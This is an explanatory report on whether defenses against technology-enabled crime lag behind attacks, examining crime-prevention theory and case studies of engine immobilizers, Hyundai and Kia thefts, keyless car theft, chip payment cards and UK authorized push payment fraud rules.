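# Do defenses against technology-enabled crime only arrive after attacks, and can AI break that pattern?

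## The claim, and how to date an attack and its defense

Technology-enabled crime is crime that a new tool or system makes possible, cheaper or larger in scale. Examples include payment card fraud and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Such crime is much older than the computer. In *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), the British criminologist Paul Ekblom mentions a silver-plated bronze forgery made shortly after the Greeks introduced silver coinage, in about 600 BC.

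Many people who study or police technology-enabled crime hold that protection comes late. Offenders find a weakness, victims lose money, and somebody pays for a defense only afterward. The Police Foundation's *Crime prevention must become a central, systematised feature of public policy* (2026) describes an arms race in which police forces are falling further behind, though it doesn't quantify the gap. If this view is right, artificial intelligence, which both criminals and defenders now use, should bring the same delay. The view is harder to check than it sounds, because whether a defense was late depends on which two dates one compares.

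### Harvest and retrofit

The usual form of the claim comes from Ken Pease, another British criminologist, who described a sequence. A firm releases a product without thinking about how people might misuse it. Offenders work out how to exploit it, and a wave of offenses follows, which Pease called a crime harvest. The maker or the owners then retrofit, meaning that they add protection to something already in use. Ekblom's winter 2001–02 article *Future Imperfect* repeats Pease's dry remark that there were no recorded car thefts in the 1850s, and gives the mobile phone as an example of the sequence.

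Ekblom argued in 1997 that a security measure added after a product is made is never as efficient as one designed in from the start. Unprotected buildings and cars also stay in use for years, leaving people exposed to crime until the owners replace them. Pease's *Cracking crime through design* (2002) therefore proposed removing opportunities for crime by changing the things people buy and use rather than trying to change people.

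Businesses sometimes accept a harvest knowingly, though, as Ekblom's supermarket example suggests. The old counter shop, small and well staffed, was close to perfect at preventing crime. The supermarket gave thieves far more opportunity, but sales were so high that its owners put up with the losses for a while. Store detectives and electronic tags came later. That delay was arguably sensible for the owners, but delay looks worse when somebody else bears the loss. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, introducing a 2005 volume on designing crime out of products, found that manufacturers have resisted changes where the crime did not hurt them directly.

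In *Future Imperfect*, Ekblom ranks the possible responses. The least desirable is to react once a harvest is under way. Scanning is better, because someone can notice a new kind of confidence trick early and spread the alert fast. The best is anticipation, which he describes as "seeing the wave coming and taking avoiding action," though he adds that false alarms can also be costly. Governments have mostly reacted. Clarke and Newman give the example of the 1982 Tylenol poisonings in Chicago, after which the US government quickly mandated standards for tamper-proof packaging.

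### The arms race

Even a defense that arrives in time may not last. Ekblom wrote in 1997 that any preventive measure is certain to become obsolete eventually, and Ekblom (1999), in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, illustrates this with the history of the safe. By about 1900, safe makers had turned to manganese steel, which resisted drilling and fire. After the First World War, the oxyacetylene torch made those safes vulnerable, and makers responded by alternating layers of steel with layers of copper, which carried the heat away. Safecrackers then switched to attacking the locks. After the Second World War, harder drill bits briefly got through the walls again, until makers developed laminates that broke most of them. Meanwhile, better alarms left thieves too little time to work, and those who could not acquire the expensive equipment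 and expertise to defeat the alarms had to give up safecracking.

Ekblom calls this a Red Queen's game, after the Lewis Carroll character in whose country one must keep running to stay in the same place. The name fits the middle of this history better than its end, because one side can win a long arms race. Individual measures did become obsolete, as he says, but safecrackers nearly disappeared.

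The safe also shows why we have to date techniques rather than products. Manganese steel resisted the drills of 1900 but not the torch. Ekblom separates design failure, where a new product falls short of what criminals can already do, from design obsolescence, where criminals acquire tools that defeat a design that used to work. Both end in a retrofit, but only design failure supports the complaint that nobody thought about crime beforehand.

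In *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, the American criminologist Sam McQuade tried to develop a theory of the arms race. He sorts crimes by how familiar they are. Ordinary crimes, such as theft, happen routinely, and police understand them. Adaptive crimes, such as releasing a new computer virus, are incremental variations on ordinary ones. New crimes use technology in a radically different way, and at first investigators may not recognize them and prosecutors may have no law that fits. In 1988, Robert Morris Jr. released the first internet worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and prosecutors had difficulty with the case even though a federal computer crime statute had recently come into force.

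In McQuade's account a new crime becomes adaptive as others copy it, and ordinary once police and lawmakers catch up. He calls the whole rise and decline a technology crime wave and proposes a formula for its size:

M = (C × I × D) / (R × U)

C stands for the complexity of the crime, I for its intensity (harm and public outrage), and D for its diffusion (how often and in how many jurisdictions it occurs in a given period). R and U are the degree to which people recognize and understand it. Other things equal, doubling understanding halves the wave. The formula is only a sketch, because McQuade gives no measured values, concedes that the line between new and adaptive crime is subjective, and says the theory still needs data for testing.

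His idea of lag time, the period from the emergence of a new crime to the development and use of countermeasures, is more useful. He treats the passage of legislation as the sign that countermeasures have arrived. That is a mistake for the purposes of this report, because a legislature can outlaw an offense without making any machine less vulnerable to it, and engineers can block a technique that no law mentions.

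### Five dates

A fairer test of whether defenses arrive late uses five dates for each technique. The table lists them for an invented example, a door lock that opens by radio signal.

| Date | What counts | The invented lock |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | A public account specific enough for others to check | 2010: a researcher shows that a copied signal opens the lock |
| First working defense | A protection that stops the technique, on sale or in service | 2012: the maker sells a version whose signal changes with each use |
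| First known criminal use | An offense that someone has traced to the technique | 2014: a burglar enters a house with a copied signal |
| Wide deployment | Most of the exposed people or machines have the protection | 2019: most locks in use are the new version |
| Measured fall in harm | Offenses or losses drop in figures that someone has collected | 2021: burglaries by copied signal fall by half |

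Lead time is the time from the credible public warning to the first known criminal use, here four years. Defense lag is the time from that first use to the wide deployment of a working defense, here five years. The lag is negative if deployment comes first. The maker can truthfully say that its defense was ready two years before the first burglary. A householder who lost her jewelry in 2018 through an old lock can also truthfully say that protection took years too long, because she is comparing a different pair of dates.

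The size of early losses matters as well as their date, because an anticipatory defense is one that is widely in place before criminals use the technique at scale. A single burglar in 2014 does not amount to use at scale. If burglars in general took up signal copying only in 2020, the lock would count as an anticipatory defense despite its defense lag of five years. If they took it up in 2015, the lock would have the same lag but would be a retrofit that followed a harvest.

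All of these dates are somewhat uncertain. The first known use may come well after the first actual use because, as McQuade points out, new crimes can go undetected, and the true lag is then longer than the recorded one. Warnings, by contrast, are easy to find after an attack, when it is also easy to forget how many other predictions were competing for attention at the time. Showing that a defense caused a fall in harm requires some comparison with people who did not have the defense.

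Software has its own vocabulary for these events. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but only on machines where someone has installed it. The release of a patch is therefore a first working defense, and wide deployment may be years away. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before its maker has a patch, which means that where the attackers are criminals the defense lag is positive by definition. (Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, in *Displacing big data*, use the term a little differently, for attacks that nobody has seen before and that detection software therefore has no signature to match.)

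In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately and publishes only after a patch or an agreed deadline. The maker learns of the danger before the public does, so lead time, which starts from the public warning, understates how long the maker had to prepare.

### Crimes that never happened

Researchers who start from a list of crimes and ask when the defenses came will overestimate how often defenses come late. Suppose ten firms each launch a product, and four build in enough security that thieves never bother. The other six products suffer waves of theft, which the police record. A researcher who studies those six will conclude that protection always comes after the attack, when it did so for six products out of ten.

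Nobody knows what proportion of defenses arrive before attacks. In 1997 Ekblom called telephone sales "a rare example" of a system that took off only once it had credible crime prevention. Such cases may be rare, or they may seem rare because criminologists seldom have reason to study a system that nobody is robbing. Clarke and Newman count hundreds of products that makers have modified at manufacture to frustrate criminals, going back to the end of the seventeenth century, when mints began milling the edges of silver coins so that people could not clip off the metal. Milled coins are an ambiguous precedent, because each new coin left the mint already protected, but mints introduced milling in response to people who had been clipping coins for some time. Clarke and Newman also note that researchers have evaluated relatively few product changes.

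The missing record may be part of the reason defenses arrive late. The Police Foundation says prevention is "hard to measure, and thus hard to fund." After a crime harvest, a budget committee can see how many victims there were and how much they lost.

The same gap makes it easy to claim too much for prevention, because the maker of a security device can take credit for crimes that nobody was going to commit. A claim that a defense prevented a crime needs some evidence that the crime was coming, such as a public demonstration that the attack worked or failed attempts by real offenders. Losses at a similar target that lacked the protection would be stronger evidence.

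### Crimes that moved

A fall in one crime can also mislead, because offenders who find one target, place or method blocked may move to another, which criminologists call displacement. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review of studies published up to March 2021, lists six kinds: offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of crime, or different offenders may take their place.

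The evidence suggests that displacement does not usually cancel the gains from prevention, as people often assume it does. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. It found displacement in 26 percent of the 574 observations drawn from those evaluations, and where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain. CREST reports a higher figure, with signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies, or 55 percent. Part of the difference is probably due to counting, because one evaluation can yield half a dozen observations, while CREST counts a study if it found any form of displacement. CREST also found the opposite effect, a drop in crime at nearby places or times that the measure did not cover, in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it.

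This reassurance may not extend far to technology-enabled crime, because the research is mostly about measures in physical places, such as police patrols, cameras, street lighting and gates. Of CREST's 38 studies with displacement, 28 found a shift of location, one found a shift of target and three found a change of method. CREST says that far less is known about shifts of target and method, which are the main concern with fraud or hacking, where an offender can change victims without travelling. Hutchings and colleagues describe such a change in airline ticket fraud. Offenders used to buy tickets mainly with other people's credit card details. As detection of those payments improved, they moved to hijacking loyalty-point accounts, stealing travel agents' logins and breaking into business accounts, so figures for card fraud alone would have made the improved detection look like a success.

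Official categories make such shifts hard to see. Ekblom and Pease (2014), in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, point out that offenses keep the same crime label even when their nature and method change, which makes recorded crime a poor guide to trends. Researchers can address this by also looking at neighboring offenses, and occasionally they have. American mobile phone companies lost more than $800 million in 1995 to cloning, in which a fraudster copies a phone's identity and makes calls at the owner's expense. The companies then changed their software systems extensively and almost eliminated cloning. Clarke and Newman report that other kinds of mobile phone fraud rose only modestly afterwards, so most of the crime seems to have stopped rather than shifted to those other kinds.

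## Car theft and the engine immobilizer

Recorded car thefts in the United Kingdom stayed low for the first half of the twentieth century. The true number was higher, because until 1968 the figures left out any vehicle that the owner got back, and recovered vehicles later made up most of the total. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the British Home Office, reports that the country had nearly 150,000 motor vehicles by 1909. The earliest vehicles had open cabs and almost nothing to stop a thief. Registration plates arrived in 1904, partly to make stolen vehicles harder to resell, and London's police were worried about theft by 1918.

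Car thefts rose in the 1950s and 1960s along with the number of cars, and governments began to require steering column locks, which hold the steering wheel fixed when the key is out. West Germany made them compulsory in 1961 on every car, including those already on the road, and thefts fell 20 percent in three years. Thefts then rose again, roughly in line with the number of cars, and some thieves seem to have turned to motorcycles. Britain and the United States required the locks only on new cars, so protection spread slowly. Thefts in England and Wales did not fall immediately, though by the late 1970s they had stopped growing faster than the number of vehicles.

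In 1985, Ekblom and Southall argued that carmakers could greatly improve security at little cost and with no inconvenience to the driver. Central locking and alarms spread, but a fifth of the car thieves interviewed in Greater Manchester for a 1992 paper claimed they could get into a car and drive it away within 30 seconds. Recorded vehicle theft in England and Wales peaked in 1993.

### How the immobilizer works, and why makers fitted it

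Many thieves of that period hot-wired cars, starting the engine without a key by bypassing the ignition lock. An electronic immobilizer prevents this by requiring a code as well as a key. *Effectiveness of Electronic Immobilization* (Brown, 2004) describes the usual version, in which a small transponder inside the key sends the code by radio. Unless the car receives the right code, the immobilizer keeps the ignition, the fuel system or the starter cut off. The driver does nothing except take out the key, and most owners don't know they have an immobilizer.

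Immobilizers appeared on a few expensive models around 1990. In 1992 Britain's Home Office published its first Car Theft Index, which graded models by how often they were stolen, hoping that buyers would notice and manufacturers would respond. Insurers also had an interest in preventing theft because they paid the claims, and by 1997 the German company Allianz was compiling data on which models had immobilizers as standard. But insurers and owners don't pay for the police time that thefts take up, so they may buy less protection than is best for society. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) give this as the classic economic argument for government intervention.

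In November 1995, after a steep rise in car theft that followed the opening of the Iron Curtain, the European Union required immobilizers in all new passenger cars sold from October 1998. Carmakers began fitting them before the deadline. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998, and a 1996 trade survey found them standard on 95 percent of British-made models.

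The rule seems to have mattered more than the rankings or the insurers. Immobilizers went on sale in the United States at about the same time as in Europe, and American insurers had the same reason to want them, but the United States did not require them. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that twenty years later, about a third of cars on American roads had an immobilizer, compared with almost 90 percent in the Netherlands. Few owners added security devices themselves; in a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90 percent of car owners reported having none beyond what had come with the car.

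### What the device achieved in the Netherlands

Van Ours and Vollaard used cars' year of manufacture to study the immobilizer's effect on theft. The device became standard on the Volkswagen Golf in 1995 but on the Renault Clio only in 1998, so for a few years new Golfs had it and new Clios did not. Protection therefore depended on a car's model and year, rather than on the buyer's caution or the risk to the particular car. Simply comparing cars with and without immobilizers would mislead, because cars with them are newer and the risk of theft changes with age. Comparing years before and after the rule would also mislead, because theft was changing for other reasons.

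They took 24 models and every recorded theft of them in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Each of their 3,597 observations is the theft rate for one model of one age in one calendar year, such as four-year-old Golfs in 1999. They then estimated this equation:

ln(theft rate) = β × I + year effect + age effect + model effect + year-of-manufacture effect + error

I is the share of those cars that had an immobilizer as standard, and β measures the device's effect on theft. The other terms account for anything that made theft more common in a given calendar year, at a given age, for a given model or for all cars built in the same year. The method assumes that no other security feature spread as suddenly in the same few years. Central locking and alarms, the most likely alternatives, spread much more gradually.

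The estimate of β was −0.72, which the working paper reports as a 72 percent lower risk of theft. Part of that gap came from thieves switching to older cars. Unprotected cars had a coefficient of +0.26 once protected cars of the same model were on the market, though this estimate is imprecise. Subtracting this displacement leaves −0.46, or a 46 percent reduction, which the paper's abstract rounds to 50. A rougher estimate from the paper's graphs is also 50 percent, from a 75 percent gap minus 25 percent for displacement.

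*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published three years later, puts the reduction at 40 percent after displacement. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the earlier version treated changes in a logarithm as percentage changes. A change of −0.46 in the logarithm multiplies the theft rate by e^−0.46, or about 0.63, which is a fall of 37 percent rather than 46. Likewise, −0.72 corresponds to a fall of 51 percent rather than 72. The raw averages fit this reading, since thieves took 3.9 of every 1,000 unprotected cars a year and 1.9 of every 1,000 protected ones. The published 40 percent is therefore the better figure.

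Immobilizers cost about 1,700 euros for each theft they prevented. Before the device became standard, thieves took about 0.5 percent of Dutch cars each year. Cutting that by 40 percent prevents the theft of 0.2 percent of cars a year, or 2.9 percent over an average car's life of 14.5 years. Preventing one theft therefore takes about 34 immobilizers, at 50 euros each. (The working paper's estimate of a 46 percent cut gave 30 cars and 1,500 euros.) The studies that van Ours and Vollaard cite put the cost of a vehicle theft to society between 5,000 and 12,000 euros. If theft would have halved anyway for other reasons, the cost per prevented theft would be about 3,400 euros, which is still less than the lowest of those figures.

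The immobilizer's estimated effect was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for bigger ones. For executive cars, which thieves took most often, it was too small to distinguish from zero. This is probably because cheap cars on the street attracted joyriders and people who wanted a ride home, while professionals stole expensive cars to order and could put more effort into each theft. Brown reached a similar conclusion from British figures for 1998 to 2001. Joyriding had fallen, but there were signs that professionals had found ways around the immobilizer. It was still useful, though, since the Dutch data show it was about as effective in cars built up to ten years after it became standard.

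### How much of the wider fall was due to immobilizers

Vehicle crime in England and Wales fell to about a fifth of its mid-1990s level over the following two decades. Morgan and colleagues warn against giving the immobilizer all the credit. Thefts began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5 percent of vehicles on the road had an immobilizer, and at first they fell sharply for unprotected cars as well. Burglary rose and fell along almost the same path, which immobilizers can hardly explain. Two exploratory models, neither with a control group, suggested that immobilizers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in thefts of vehicles.

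The international evidence is stronger, because countries reached the same level of protection at different times. Morgan and colleagues estimated when half of each country's vehicles had an immobilizer, then compared recorded thefts in the five years before and after that point.

| Country | Required on new cars from | Half of vehicles protected by | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
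|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | No rule | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Their estimate for the United States is higher than van Ours and Vollaard's, so the American date is uncertain. Thefts fell steeply in North America several years after they did in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia, as one would expect if immobilizers caused the falls. The evidence from Britain is weaker, because thefts there had already fallen by about a third before half of its vehicles had immobilizers.

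CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of tested crime programs, rates immobilizers as effective on the basis of a 2001 Australian study by Potter and Thomas. They compared theft rates for cars with six kinds of immobilizer against those for other cars, mostly from 1990 to 2000. Of the stolen cars in their data, 106,620 had no immobilizer and 10,286 had one. Those counts alone are weak evidence because far fewer cars had the device, but cars with immobilizers also had significantly lower theft rates. They did not examine whether thieves had moved to unprotected cars, or address models whose thefts were already falling before the makers added the device.

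Displacement probably was a serious problem in Australia for a time. National thefts kept rising until 2001, and Morgan and colleagues think thieves still had enough unprotected cars to choose from. Western Australia tried to reduce the number of unprotected cars by subsidizing immobilizers for existing vehicles from 1997. Only some owners installed them, so the state made them compulsory in 1999. It is the only place where Morgan and colleagues found owners adding immobilizers in significant numbers.

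The immobilizer was a late defense. If thieves were already hot-wiring cars when thefts took off in the 1960s, it came more than 30 years after the attack in England and Wales. Neglect explains only part of that delay, since nobody was selling electronic immobilizers in 1965. Once they went on sale, it still took eight to fourteen years, depending on the country, for half of all vehicles to have one, largely because the rules covered only new cars.

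### Hyundai and Kia

Most carmakers in the United States adopted immobilizers without being forced to, but Hyundai and Kia left this well-known defense out of many of their cars. Immobilizers were standard on only 17 percent of their 2011 models, compared with 92 percent of other brands' models, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). For 2015 models, the figures were 26 and 96 percent. Hyundai and Kia did not close the gap completely until their 2023 models.

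Until 2020, the omission seemed to do owners no harm, and theft claims for Hyundai and Kia were close to the national average. Claims began to climb in mid-2020, and in 2021 people started posting social media videos that showed how to start the cars without a key. By the second half of 2023, theft claims for the two brands were more than 11 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020, and more than eight times as frequent as for other brands.

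This is close to the comparison needed to show that immobilizers prevented thefts, because other makers' cars were on the same streets in the same years and had no such surge. Those makers had installed immobilizers before this wave of thefts began. Hyundai and Kia owners suffered a crime harvest about 30 years after immobilizers first went on sale. The videos singled out the two brands, so notoriety may explain some of the gap, but the brands were notorious because their cars lacked immobilizers.

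In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade. An upgraded car starts only with a key in the ignition, and it carries a window sticker to deter thieves. The upgrade is a weaker defense than a factory immobilizer because it works only if the driver locks the car with the remote fob, and many people use the switch on the door instead. Some cars could not get the upgrade because they had no alarm system.

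The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyzes American insurance claims, compared eligible cars with and without the upgrade. Through December 2023, upgraded cars had 53 percent fewer theft claims, which include claims for stolen parts and belongings, and 64 percent fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. They also had 61 percent more vandalism claims, presumably because thieves broke a window or damaged the steering column before finding that the car wouldn't start.

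A later bulletin, the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), adds another year of data and gives smaller differences. Theft claims were 46 percent lower for upgraded cars than for cars without the upgrade, and whole-vehicle thefts were 52 percent lower, while vandalism claims were 50 percent higher. Thefts of cars without the upgrade were also falling, which narrowed the gap, so the smaller differences don't necessarily mean the upgrade had become less effective. Thieves may have heard that these cars were no longer easy to take, or the fad may have worn off. Owners also chose whether to get the upgrade, so more careful owners could account for some of the difference, although the institute adjusted for location, the driver's age and several other factors.

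By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen about 70 percent from their peak in mid-2023, but there were still 10 or 11 a year per 1,000 insured vehicles, compared with fewer than three for all makes. Progress was slow partly because each owner had to bring the car in. Nearly two years after the launch, only 41 percent of eligible Hyundais in the institute's records had the upgrade. Meanwhile, the companies settled a class action by owners for $200 million. They later agreed to reinforce the steering columns of more than four million cars from model years 2011 to 2022, as Cars.com reported in *Hyundai, Kia to Address Theft Vulnerability by Upgrading 4 Million Vehicles*.

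### Keyless cars

Thieves also found ways to steal cars with immobilizers. Some stole the key first, by burgling the owner's house or, more rarely, by robbery, so a minority of thefts became more harmful even as the total fell. Van Ours and Vollaard report that about ten years after the device became standard, thieves had also learned to reprogram a car's electronics to start it without the original key. Reprogramming takes equipment and technical knowledge that most casual thieves lack.

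When Morgan and colleagues looked at such tools in 2016, they were puzzled that so few people seemed to use them. They thought there might be fewer would-be thieves, the price and planning might put opportunists off, or cameras might have made theft riskier. They were most worried that word might not have spread yet. The Hyundai and Kia videos later showed how quickly word can spread, though those cars had no immobilizer.

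Keyless entry gave thieves another way to steal cars. A keyless car unlocks and starts when it receives a signal from the owner's fob. Relay devices pick up that signal and reproduce it, so a thief can take the car while the fob is still inside the house. The immobilizer works as designed, but it accepts the reproduced signal as the fob's. Auto Express reported in *Keyless car theft device being sold online for £20k* that criminals could buy such equipment for more than £20,000, and that owning it was still legal in Britain. At that price, the buyers are presumably organized gangs rather than joyriders.

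The British government has responded by outlawing the tools. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, import, adapt, supply or possess an electronic device for use in stealing vehicles or their contents, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A defendant who claims a legitimate reason, such as security testing, needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. The ban may make the equipment scarcer and riskier to hold, but it does not fix the weaknesses in cars that the devices exploit.

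Under the Crime and Policing Act, the ban on possessing vehicle-theft devices takes effect only on a date that a minister sets, and in July 2026 the law firm DWF still listed the Act's measures on these devices as awaiting that step. NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, a notice welcoming the Act, nonetheless describes possession without a legitimate purpose as already a crime. By July 2026, police could already enter premises without a warrant to seize stolen goods that they had located by electronic tracking, DWF notes, although thieves can use signal jammers to block a car's tracker.

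## Payment cards, chips and who pays for fraud

American banks and shops moved from the magnetic stripe to the chip because card networks such as Visa and Mastercard changed the rules on who paid when a criminal used a copied card. No law required the switch to chips, whereas a law did require European carmakers to fit immobilizers to every new car.

A magnetic stripe stores the card's details as a fixed pattern, so a terminal reads the same data at every purchase. Anyone who reads the stripe once can write a working copy onto another card. Criminals collect the data by hiding a reader in the card slot of a cash machine or an unattended terminal, such as a railway ticket machine, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, which compiles the report from its members' figures.

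A chip is a tiny computer that holds a secret key. At each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the payment details, and the chip uses the key to calculate a code from them. The bank that issued the card checks the code with a matching key and approves the payment only if the code is right. The key never leaves the card and each payment needs a different code, so a thief who records the whole exchange can't use it to copy the card or make another payment. Many countries also require a PIN, a secret number that the customer types in, which makes a stolen card harder to use.

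French banks had put chips on their cards by the early 1990s. British banks ran trials in the 1990s and chose a national changeover in 2002. American Banker's *Britain's Retail Revolution* reported that the main reason was a steep rise in card fraud, which by one estimate had tripled in six years. Murdoch (2010), in *Chip & PIN 5 years on*, dates the British rollout to 2003–2005 and says the system became mandatory in 2006. The American card networks announced their new rules only in 2011 and 2012, and the rules took effect on October 1, 2015.

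### Why the United States came last

Governments elsewhere often drove the switch to chip cards, but in the United States they left it to the industry. Banks had to issue the cards and shops had to buy terminals to read them, but neither had much reason to invest before the other did. Finextra's *House of cards*, a summary of research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, attributes slow American progress on card security to conflicts of interest, inadequate incentives and a lack of coordination.

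The losses were also bearable. In 2006, criminals took about 9 cents of every $100 that Americans paid by card. That was far more than the 2 cents they took in Spain, but it was still a small cost of doing business, and the industry put up with it much as Ekblom's supermarket owners put up with shoplifting.

Richard Oliver of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta warned that criminals would keep migrating to the United States if it stayed with a less secure standard than other countries, Electronic Payments International reported. In 2012, 2015 and 2016, the American rate of in-person card fraud was more than three times the rates in Australia, France and the United Kingdom, according to the Atlanta Fed's *We're Number 1 but Why* (2020). The gap fits Oliver's prediction but doesn't show that criminals had moved.

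### The liability shift

The networks broke the deadlock with a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of fraud to the party that failed to adopt a protection. Suppose a criminal copies the stripe on Maria's card and uses the copy to buy a $600 laptop in a shop. Before October 2015, Maria's bank would refund her once she reported the purchase, and would generally bear the loss. The shop would keep its $600, so a better terminal would save it nothing.

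Since then, who pays for fraud has depended on who has adopted chips. The combinations below follow Visa's guide for merchants, *EMV Liability Shift*. EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

| Maria's real card | The shop's terminal | Who bears the $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | The bank |
| Stripe only | Chip | The bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | The shop |
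| Chip | Chip | The bank, though the copy should normally fail |

In the third case the bank takes back the $600, and the shop has already lost the laptop. A bank that issued chip cards could pass its counterfeit losses to any shop with an old terminal. As more banks did this, old terminals became more expensive to keep. Banks and shops could each cut their own losses by upgrading, so neither had to trust the other to go first.

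The rule worked quickly compared with the immobilizer. The Kansas City Fed found that chips were used for less than 5 percent of in-person credit and debit card spending in 2015 and nearly 90 percent by 2022. Gas stations took longest because the card networks postponed the stations' deadline to October 2020. But France had used chips for more than 20 years by 2015, so most of the American delay came before the rule.

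### What happened to counterfeiting

British losses to counterfeit cards fell 87 percent, from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance dates the start of the decline to 2008, two years after chips became mandatory. The decline was delayed partly because criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe on a British card and use the copy in a country without chips, so British banks needed other countries to upgrade too.

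Counterfeit card losses in the United States fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) reports a much larger drop, but only for merchants that had installed chip terminals. Across all merchants, the drop between September 2015 and September 2018 was 48 percent, the trade news site PYMNTS reported from the same data. The 48 percent figure is the better guide, because criminals could take copied cards to shops that had not upgraded.

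Later figures for debit cards are worse. In the United States, counterfeiting on networks such as Visa and Mastercard cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending in 2015. The cost fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 but rose to 9.1 cents in 2021, compared with about 0.1 cents for all cards in Australia and France. In 2023 the American figure was still 8.0 cents, according to a February 2026 update from the Kansas City Fed.

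The likely explanation is that American cards still carry the stripe alongside the chip, and terminals can fall back on it when a chip seems to be broken. Criminals exploit this with counterfeit cards whose chips don't work. American banks also mostly left out the PIN on these networks, and losses there from lost and stolen debit cards tripled, from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023. Almost everyone now has a chip card, but the chip does limited good while the stripe still works.

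### The move to online purchases

A chip does not protect a purchase made by typing a card number into a website. Before the United States switched to chip cards, Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* pointed out that new kinds of fraud had emerged in countries that adopted them, and that the cards would not end fraud.

The first American figures look like displacement. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person card fraud fell by $0.77 billion while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Growth in online shopping explains only part of the rise, because remote fraud per $100 spent also went up, from 15.5 cents to 18.7 cents. Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

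A longer data series for debit cards makes the American case less clear. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate of remote fraud rose faster in the two years before the changeover to chips than in the two years after it. In many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, by contrast, remote fraud surged straight afterward. Hayashi suggests that the United States differed because criminals there could still commit fraud in shops, so they had less need to switch to remote fraud, and because American firms already had fairly good tools for detecting online fraud by 2015.

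3D Secure, which asks online shoppers for a one-time passcode or other proof of identity, is one of the tools that reduced online fraud in other countries. In the United States, the merchant normally bears the cost of online fraud, but the card's issuer bears it if the merchant used 3D Secure. Relatively few American merchants have adopted it, so this liability shift has been a weaker incentive than the one for chips.

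In Britain, remote purchase fraud caused £423.5 million of losses in 2025, or 71 percent of all card fraud losses. That was about the same as the £432.3 million lost in 2016, but the number of cases had more than doubled to 3.2 million. Passcodes had made each theft less profitable, and criminals responded by talking customers into revealing the codes. Total card fraud still fell by about a third as a share of spending between 2016 and 2025, so displacement canceled only part of the gain.

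The American changes also shifted fraud losses away from banks. Banks bore 59.8 percent of debit card fraud losses in 2011 and 28.3 percent in 2023, while the merchants' share rose from 38.3 to 49.9 percent, according to Federal Reserve figures in Mass Market Retailers' *Fed report*. The remainder, presumably borne by cardholders, grew from about 2 percent to about 22 percent. The liability shift did not change cardholders' legal protection, and Hayashi could not establish why they were losing more. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud.

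### Payments that victims send themselves

Criminals can get around all of these checks by persuading customers to make the payment themselves. British banks call this authorized push payment fraud. The criminal may pose as the victim's bank or a supplier, sometimes with a cloned voice, or sell goods or investments that don't exist. British losses from this fraud rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorized payments fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million.

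Banks have had some success against impostors. Before a transfer goes through, they can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. Scams in which the money goes to someone the victim didn't mean to pay accounted for more than half of these losses in 2020 but less than a quarter in 2025. The name check is little help when the victim wants to pay the criminal, as in an investment scam, and losses from that kind of fraud reached a record.

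Until 2024, whether a British scam victim got the money back depended heavily on the bank. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code reimbursed 68 percent of their customers' losses, while most firms outside it reimbursed 17 percent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. The PSR made reimbursement mandatory for domestic bank transfers on October 7, 2024.

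The victim's bank must now normally refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money must pay half of the refund. If a criminal tricks a customer into sending £10,000, for example, the customer's bank may deduct up to £100, so it refunds at least £9,900 and recovers half of that from the receiving bank. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing, although criminals used their accounts to collect the money.

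The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It does not cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, ordinary disputes with a seller or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. A bank can refuse a claim from a customer who was not careful enough, for instance by ignoring its warnings, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

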